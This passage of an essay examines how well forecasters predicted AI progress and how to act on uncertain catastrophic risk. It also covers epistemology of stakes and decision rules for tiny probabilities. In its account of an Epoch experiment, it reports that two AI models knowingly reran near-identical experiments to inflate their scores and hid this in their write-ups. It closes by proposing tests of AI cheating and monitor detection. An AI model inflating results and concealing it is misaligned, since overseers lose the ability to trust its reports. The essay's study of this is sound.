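So it is unfair to demand that someone who warns of extinction point to an earlier extinction that somebody predicted correctly. But this doesn't excuse every failed forecast. The broadcaster Harold Camping said that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011 and the end of the world five months later. Both dates passed, which proved him wrong and was a good reason to distrust his method. Ehrlich's predicted famines would have left billions of people alive to confirm them, so his forecast should be judged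 like any other. The lack of recorded successes also isn't evidence that the danger is real, since we would see the same lack if there had never been any danger.

People who predict survival benefit from the same effect. Karnofsky credits Heinlein with predicting that humanity would not die out, which many of his contemporaries may have doubted. But anyone alive to check that prediction will find it correct. A fair comparison would leave it out and judge both those who warn of extinction and those who dismiss the danger by their forecasts of events that people can live through, such as smaller accidents or the progress of the technology they disagree about.

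## How forecasts about AI have turned out

AI provides the best-recorded recent test of scepticism about great change. Since 2022, forecasters have given probabilities for many specific results in AI, and some have also estimated the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe. We can now check their forecasts of AI progress and ask how much their accuracy should affect our trust in the forecasts of catastrophe.

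### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others do the same.

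The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasts about 2100, so for questions about years after 2030 they rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. This tests how well participants know other people's opinions, which may be wrong.

These were the median estimates for AI, from Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
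|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10 percent of humans within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 humans alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. But when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

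*The Extinction Tournament*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree, but they didn't. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as good Bayesians. It is less puzzling if people look mainly for support for their own views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

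Commenting on the institute's announcement of the results, some participants gave more mundane explanations for the failure to agree. One recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous people and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The failure to agree is therefore weak evidence about the quality of either side's arguments.

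The experts may also have been unusually worried before the tournament. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how someone asks for them. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested this.

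### The questions with known answers

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI did so in July 2025. This table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

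| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further from the truth. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result a probability between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get a Bayes factor of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four depended on how fast the same kind of AI model improved. If we treat them as one surprise, the factor is only about 2 to 4.

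The superforecasters and the experts also overestimated progress in some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

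Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple forecast of no change or one that current trends would continue. This was partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who concluded from the AI questions that people should always expect more change would have done badly on green technology.

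### Forecasts since 2025

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, assessed a newer set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Looking back over 18 months, he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
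| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
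| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | AI found a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both test scores, so the typical forecast missed by even more. He forecast that AI would score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close to that score more than three years early. The maths forecast in the last row came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

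The longer trend is just as steep. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase, or between ten and eleven doublings. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were still improving fast.

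Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and scored his own, so his essay isn't impartial. But he included his worst misses, and the tournament's organisers had found the same pattern in forecasts made three years earlier. The bigger limitation is that his examples aren't independent. AI began improving faster in 2024, and anyone who expected it to slow down again would have been wrong about most of the measures at once.

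### Why most forecasters expected too little

It is tempting to conclude that these forecasters recoiled from dramatic conclusions. The evidence for this is thin.

Todd gives more ordinary reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between it and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. A score of 4 percent that doubles every six months will reach 64 percent after two years, but someone who saw it rise from 4 to 8 and expects another four points every six months will predict 20 percent. Todd had also expected that having new mathematical ideas would be much harder for AI than solving hard problems with known answers.

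The teams in the 2022 tournament had to write down their reasons, and Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists the main ones they gave for expecting advanced AI to take longer. Most concerned the technology or outside events. Making models larger might stop improving them, good training data might run out, the last steps might be the hardest, and a war or a recession might interrupt the work. One argument was that we might live in a simulation in which nobody can build such AI.

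The teams also argued that AI forecasts had a poor record, and mentioned Kurzweil's mistakes. When others pointed to impressive recent progress, some replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past. Of the listed arguments, this is the closest to a distrust of dramatic conclusions. The poor record was a fair reason for a low prior, given the early optimism of people such as Simon. But a few failed forecasts from the 1960s are weak evidence of how quickly a new kind of system will improve, especially when people can measure its progress every few months.

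Distrust of dramatic conclusions does not seem to explain the missed forecasts. If it did, people who doubted an AI catastrophe should also have predicted slower progress in the short run. The tournament's organisers compared the participants who were most and least worried about AI on 45 short-range indicators, and found surprisingly high agreement. Most of the missed forecasts also concerned undramatic results, such as a computer program scoring well on an exam, which people can predict without believing that civilisation is about to change.

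Distrust may still have affected forecasts of larger changes. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 13 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. The survey defined this as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that transformed the world as profoundly. Yet in the tournament, they gave a median date of 2060 for an AI system that could pass four demanding tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges tried to tell it from a human. The grander description may have made them more sceptical, but AI that fit it would also be harder to build.

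Some superforecasters gave inconsistent answers. The median forecast was a 3.8 percent chance that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, but only a 3 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. An event can't be less likely when it has 30 more years to happen.

Todd found one clear case of ridicule. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted AI's progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The forecast turned out to be right. But Marcus's phrase doesn't show why he dismissed it, and one example can't explain why the typical researcher was out by almost 30 years. To find out whether enormity itself affects forecasts, researchers could ask two groups to forecast the same technical result and tell only one group that it might transform civilisation.

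### Forecasts that were too fast

Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that readers should have expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months. The error is small for six-month forecasts, but if long-range forecasts slip by the same proportion, something promised in ten years could take 30.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly begins to improve itself, also predicted slightly faster progress than has occurred. Todd cites an assessment that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly as the scenario described, which still makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. It underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue rate at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may have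 been too high.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that forecasts of explosive progress usually assume AI will soon do AI research by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this ability by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training AI. The researchers compared the models' results with a method humans had recently published, which neither model had seen.

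Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after the researchers allowed for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would produce some better scores. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that the models recognised in their recorded reasoning that the reruns would inflate their results. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still didn't match it.

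Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but also that progress has been "exceptionally fast". Their test covers only one invention, and a model could be very useful to human researchers even if it could not make such an invention alone.

AI also does worse at ordinary office work than its exam results suggest. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. The best models scored 65 percent on average. The usual tests favour tasks that are easy to mark, and companies sometimes train their models specifically for those tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including two newer and stronger ones, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

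Economic growth has not accelerated sharply either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that American workers outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It raised the figure to 2.4 percent in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. The average since 1947 is 2.2 percent. Output per hour doubles in about 29 years at 2.4 percent a year, whereas an economy growing by 15 percent a year, the threshold in the tournament's question about world output, would double in five years.

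Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. The bureau's estimate a month earlier had been 3.6 percent, and one quarter's figure can easily be a temporary fluctuation, so this is weak evidence that the rapid transformation some people expect has begun.

Growth in 2026 has been ordinary, so anyone who said that AI would have transformed the economy by now was wrong. But this is only weak evidence against a transformation in the 2030s. Suppose the probability of ordinary growth this year is 90 percent if that transformation is coming and 98 percent if it isn't. The Bayes factor is then 0.92, which would lower a 30 percent credence in the transformation to about 28 percent. Todd, for one, predicted in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while.

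### From fast progress to catastrophe

The same people often claim that AI will improve quickly, that it will transform the economy and that it will cause a catastrophe, so it is easy to treat the three claims as one. The evidence for the first is now very strong. AI has not yet transformed the economy, and it might not if companies are slow to use it or if it remains unreliable at a few essential tasks. Whether it causes a catastrophe also depends on whether people can control very capable AI systems, which test scores don't measure. A catastrophe could happen before AI transforms the economy, for example if people used AI to make a weapon.

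Fast progress can raise the probability of catastrophe directly, because powerful AI is one of the things such a catastrophe requires. The survey after the tournament shows roughly how much difference this should make to people with different views. The figures are medians:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
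| Human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

Suppose each column gives one person's credences. The superforecaster must then give extinction about a 0.11 percent chance if artificial general intelligence doesn't arrive by 2070, since (0.13 × 1) + (0.87 × 0.11) is about 0.225 percent. If recent progress convinces her that there is an 80 percent chance it will arrive by 2070, her estimate of the risk should rise to (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.11), or about 0.8 percent. The same change of mind should take the expert from 2 percent to about 5 percent.

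A superforecaster who learns that AI is progressing much faster than she expected should raise her estimate of the danger. But the expert's estimate would still be about six times hers, compared with nine times before. Most of their disagreement is about what would happen after such AI arrived. Carlsmith's multi-step estimate gives a similar result. If he became certain of his premise that people will be able to build such systems, his original 5 percent would rise only to about 8 percent.

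Fast progress could also raise our estimate of the probability of catastrophe by giving us more reason to trust the people who predicted that progress. Suppose a forecaster who correctly predicted fast progress puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, while on your own you would have said 1 percent. Before her prediction came true, you thought there was a 1 in 5 chance that she understood AI so much better than you that you should adopt her estimate. Your estimate at that point should have been (0.2 × 20) + (0.8 × 1), or 4.8 percent.

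Suppose a forecaster with this understanding had an 80 percent chance of predicting the fast progress, and one without it had a 40 percent chance, since she could have succeeded by extending a trend or being an optimist. Her success then has a Bayes factor of 2. The odds that she has the understanding rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and your credence in a catastrophe rises to (1/3 × 20) + (2/3 × 1), or about 7.3 percent. This is a real increase, but much smaller than the one you would get by adopting her estimate because she was right about progress.

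The example also assumes that someone who understands AI progress understands the danger too. If her success were evidence only that she was good at predicting test scores, your credence should stay at 4.8 percent, apart from any direct effect of the progress itself. The two skills probably overlap a little, because both require some knowledge of how AI systems work. But forecasting a score mostly means extending a trend in past scores, and there is no comparable trend for AI catastrophes.

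In the tournament, the institute found practically no correlation between how accurate participants were on the 38 short-range questions and how likely they thought the various long-term disasters were. The most accurate forecasters therefore didn't clearly favour either side. This is only indirect evidence about the example, because only a few of those questions were about AI and nobody can yet score the forecasts of catastrophe. But it still counts against citing the superforecasters' general record as a reason to accept their low estimates of risk, and against claiming that the worried experts have now proved their judgement.

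Evidence about how AI systems behave is more relevant to the danger than evidence about how much they can do. In Epoch's experiment, both models knowingly inflated their scores, and neither was open about it in its write-up. If AI systems often do this, and it becomes harder to detect as they improve, that would support the claim that people will struggle to control them. The inflated scores did no lasting harm, and the researchers found the problem by checking the work, which they could do because they understood the task at least as well as the models did.

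## Deciding what to do while still in doubt

People have to decide what to do about dangers such as AI before anyone knows how serious they are. A sceptic may say that nobody should act on a claim that civilisation will end until somebody knows it is true. Some philosophers think that knowledge can be harder to get when the stakes are high, but their reasons apply equally to people who claim to know that there is no danger.

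### Stakes and knowledge

The standard examples come from the philosopher Keith DeRose (1992). A man and his wife stop at the bank on a Friday afternoon to deposit their pay cheques, and find long queues. He suggests coming back on Saturday, because the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If the deposit isn't urgent, it seems right for him to say he knows the bank will be open. In the other version, they have written a large cheque that will bounce unless they deposit the money before Monday. His wife reminds him of this and points out that banks sometimes change their hours. He remains as confident as before, but says he doesn't know and had better go in and make sure (quoted in Schaffer and Knobe, *Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed*, 2012).

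DeRose's explanation is about the word "know". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology* explains that contextualists like him think the standard a person must meet for it to be true to say she "knows" something varies with the context in which people say it. Pragmatic encroachment is the bolder view that the stakes can affect whether a person knows something, even if her evidence stays the same. Jason Stanley used his own version of the bank cases to support this view in 2005. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath had already supported it in 2002 with a story about a train. A passenger in Boston says that the train stops at Foxboro, which he was told when he bought his ticket. One listener is going on holiday and doesn't care where it stops, and he seems to know that it stops there. Another urgently needs to reach Foxboro, thinks the passenger may have misheard,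 and goes to check.

Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, argue that if you know something, you can rely on it when you act. The stakes can affect whether your evidence is good enough to rely on, so they can also affect whether you know. You can avoid this conclusion by saying that knowledge requires complete certainty, but then people know very little. Fantl and McGrath accept the conclusion reluctantly and deny that higher stakes always make it harder to know.

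Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne object that the view makes knowledge too easy to gain. Suppose Jones doesn't know that the bank will be open on Saturday, and then learns that queuing on Friday would make him miss his son's birthday party. It may now be sensible for him to take the risk of waiting until Saturday, but it would be bizarre if learning about the party let him know that the bank will be open then. Fantl and McGrath reply that Jones is only taking a chance, and still can't treat the bank's opening as settled. But they admit that if he learned instead that he had until Thursday to deal with the money, their view would usually imply that he now knows the bank will be open on Saturday.

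Barz (2021), in *A Remark on the Bank Cases*, suggests that readers may interpret the speaker's claim differently depending on the stakes. When little is at stake, they take him to mean that the bank is usually open on Saturdays, which he does know. When a lot is at stake, they take him to mean that it will definitely be open this Saturday. The examples also depend on readers sharing the philosophers' reactions, but Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019) note that experiments on whether stakes affect people's judgements about knowledge have given conflicting results.

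Even if pragmatic encroachment is true, it doesn't lower anyone's credence. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe a related view, on which believing something means having a credence above a threshold that depends on practical matters. Suppose the threshold is normally 95 percent but rises to 99.9 percent when civilisation is at stake. Someone who is 97 percent confident that a new technology is safe would then no longer count as believing that it is safe, though she would still think there was a 3 percent chance of disaster. Someone who is 97 percent confident that the technology will cause a disaster would also fall below the threshold. So a sceptic can fairly tell a worried person that she doesn't know the disaster will happen, but the sceptic may not know that it won't.

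### The cost of each kind of mistake

Richard Rudner made a similar argument about science in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought that how strong it needs to be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

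A simple formula expresses his idea. Let p be the probability of a hypothesis, a the cost of accepting it if it is false, and r the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × r. Accepting is therefore better when:

p > a/(a + r)

If selling a poisonous batch of the drug would be 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the manufacturer should be more than 99.9 percent confident that the batch is safe before selling it. If selling faulty buckles would be only four times as bad as scrapping good ones, 80 percent is enough.

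Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before they tested the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. To go ahead, they had to accept the hypothesis that there was no such danger. Because the stakes were enormous, they needed very strong evidence for that hypothesis, but they didn't need strong evidence of danger before they investigated it. Rudner's argument places much of the burden of proof on whoever says that it is safe to proceed, whereas people who say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence often place all of it on whoever gives the warning.

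In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can say how probable a hypothesis is, and other people can use that probability to make their own decisions. Suppose tests make it very likely that a vaccine contains no active polio virus. That probability might justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children, so the seriousness of an error depends on how the hypothesis is used.

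Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who settles on a probability has also accepted a hypothesis, that this probability is right. But someone can be 80 percent confident of rain and decide whether to carry an umbrella without first accepting a theory about how confident she should be. Jeffrey's approach is better for enormous conclusions, because a student choosing a career and a government writing a law can use the same estimate of a danger and reasonably act differently. Rudner's argument still applies when someone has to give a yes-or-no answer, such as a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug.

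### When a lower credence changes the choice

Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $1,000. It is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.1 percent, because it then saves more than $1 on average. Someone who thinks the probability is 10 percent expects the precaution to save $100. If a sceptic persuades her that the probability is only 1 percent, she should still expect it to save $10, which is ten times what it costs, so she has no reason to change her mind about taking it.

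The lower probability does reduce how much she should be willing to spend. At 10 percent she should pay up to 100 units for the precaution, and at 1 percent only 10. The lower probability can also reverse her decision if the precaution is unreliable. If a 1-unit precaution would prevent the loss only one time in twenty, she should buy it at 10 percent but not at 1 percent, because it is worth its price only when the probability of the loss is above 2 percent. The cost of the precaution also has to include any good the same money could have done elsewhere.

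Now suppose the precaution always works but is dangerous, with a 2 percent chance of causing a separate loss of 1,000 units. Its expected cost is 1 + (0.02 × 1,000), or 21 units, so it is worth taking only if the original danger has a probability above 2.1 percent. This table shows the expected gain from each precaution after subtracting its cost:

| Precaution | Danger has a 10% probability | Danger has a 1% probability |
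|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99 | 9 |
| Dangerous | 79 | −11 |

The same fall in credence that made no difference when the precaution was safe now changes the choice. The American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976 carried a much smaller risk of this kind. The vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can paralyse people, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

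Precautions against AI differ in the same way. Requiring companies to let outsiders test their models would do fairly little harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Giving one government the power to stop AI research everywhere could do lasting harm if that government abused its power. Lowering our estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 1 percent therefore weakens the case for giving a government that power much more than it weakens the case for testing.

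### Choosing when the probability is tiny

Expected value works well in these examples, but it can lead to strange choices when there is a tiny probability of a vast payoff, as in Pascal's mugging. The leverage penalty is meant to solve this problem by lowering the probability. Other proposals keep the probability and change the decision rule. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every possible rule has an unattractive feature.

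In one thought experiment, you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. This looks like an excellent trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of about 99.8 percent, and keeps offering trades that multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 693 trades, you have only an even chance of surviving the night. After 50,000, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

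Each trade seems good, but making all of them seems mad. A rule that requires you to make them all is "reckless", because following it means giving up any certain benefit, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something big enough. A rule that requires you to stop somewhere is "timid", because following it means turning down an unlimited increase in the reward to avoid a tiny fall in its probability. The only other possibility is to rank each ticket above the one before, but not the last above the first. That ranking is intransitive, and the devil could exploit it by charging you a small fee for each trade and then another to return your first ticket.

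Following expected value is reckless, since each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that we should accept this. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive but distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities, citing a study in which jurors were just as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

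His main argument is that the alternatives are worse. One alternative is to put a limit on utility, the number that measures how much an outcome counts in a decision. Suppose the utility of n billion good lives is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n rises but never reaches it. If nobody else has ever lived, creating a billion lives for certain has a utility of 0.5. A 40 percent chance of creating ten billion has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10/11, or about 0.36, so the certain option is better.

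Now suppose that nine billion people lived good lives long ago, so utility is already 0.9. Creating another billion for certain raises it by 0.009. A 40 percent chance of creating ten billion raises it by 0.02 on average, so the gamble is now better. Wilkinson thinks it is absurd for a decision today to depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect.

Bounding utility can also lead to bad choices when no probability is small. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, you must choose between two bets on a fair coin. One gives you 10^10 years of happy life if it lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. The other gives you 10^80 happy years for heads, and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If the utility of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the limit, you should choose the first bet under this rule, to avoid a 50 percent chance of one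 more second of misery.

The philosopher Bradley Monton prefers to ignore probabilities below some threshold. He argues that we only live once, so we won't face enough long shots for one to succeed. Wilkinson replies that a whole population makes far more decisions than one person, and some of its long shots will succeed. This is a good reply for a chance of one in a million, but not for 1 in 10^100. Ten billion people who each took such a chance every second for a billion years would make only about 3 × 10^26 attempts. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many people making such decisions, but successes elsewhere do little for anyone who cares about what happens here.

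Ignoring small probabilities has a technical problem too. Suppose you have a 50 percent chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so you could end up ignoring them all under this rule. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only the extremely good and extremely bad ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below that is still no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

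The threshold also may not settle the questions people hope it will. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't undermine the case for giving priority to the far future. But applying a threshold could require each donor to a large effort to ignore her own tiny chance of making a difference, even if the effort as a whole was likely to succeed. If donors apply the threshold to the whole group's chance of success instead, they need a way to decide who belongs to the group.

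Reckless rules have serious problems of their own. Suppose a bet has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8 and so on. Its expected value is infinite but every payout is finite, so whatever you won, you would want to trade it for another try. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that, on very weak assumptions, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, however certain.

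In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox by arguing that people can stop using formal decision theory when it gives bad results, since they managed without it for most of history. This seems reasonable for the devil's tickets, because nobody needs a complete theory to refuse the 50,000th trade. It is less helpful to a donor with a one-in-a-billion chance of making a difference, because she wants to know whether the theory breaks in her case.

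These disagreements matter much less at ordinary probabilities. If the danger has a 1 percent probability, expected value favours the safe precaution, as does any rule that ignores only probabilities far below 1 percent. Bounded utility also favours it, unless the bound makes the loss count for much less.

### Finding out more

The man at the bank stops saying that he knows it will be open and goes in to ask. The man who needs to reach Foxboro checks where the train stops. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, thinks that people often lose knowledge when they could easily check before acting. Whether or not he is right, checking is a sensible response to doubt when it takes little effort and a mistake would be serious.

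People can investigate a claim without believing it. Jeffrey finds this idea in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates admits that he is not sure inquiry will succeed but insists that people are better off trying. Jeffrey supposes, for amusement, that knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of seeking it. Inquiry is then worthwhile even if its chance of success is only 1 in 1,000. Socrates has to commit himself to searching, but he can do that without believing that he will find anything.

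An investigation helps with a decision only if its result could change what someone does. In the example of the dangerous precaution, suppose the danger it guards against has a probability of 1 percent. Without more information, doing nothing is the better choice, with an expected loss of 10 units. If a study could tell you for certain whether the danger was real, you would take the precaution only if it was. Your expected loss would then be 0.01 × 21, or 0.21 units, so the study would be worth up to 9.79 units. For the safe precaution, the same study would be worth at most 0.99 units, because you would lose only 1 unit by taking the precaution without it.

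Real studies can be wrong. Suppose one gives a warning 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. A warning would raise the probability of danger from 1 percent to about 8.3 percent, so you should take the dangerous precaution. An all-clear would lower it to about 0.1 percent, so you shouldn't. Your expected loss would be about 3.3 units instead of 10, which makes the study worth up to 6.7 units. But if the study gave a warning 60 percent of the time when the danger was real and 40 percent of the time when it wasn't, a warning would raise the probability only to about 1.5 percent. That is still below 2.1 percent, so you would do nothing whatever the study found, and the study would be worthless for this decision.

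The results also have to arrive in time. A forty-day study of a fast-spreading disease may finish too late to help. It would be better to take the cheap, reversible precautions at once and wait for the study before deciding on the dangerous ones. If a catastrophe is more likely to be decades away, waiting is less risky, as long as people use the time to learn more.

Some enormous conclusions are much easier to investigate than others. Astronomers can look for an asteroid, calculate its orbit and work out whether anyone needs to deflect it. Nobody can check the claim that this century is the most influential in history in the same way, but researchers can investigate some of the dangers that might make it so. For example, they can give AI systems tasks that are easier to complete by cheating, and measure how often the systems cheat and how often monitors catch them. These tests can help a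 company decide what to do only if some results would change its plans. If the monitors missed half of the cheating, for instance, the company would have a good reason to delay giving those systems control over anything important.
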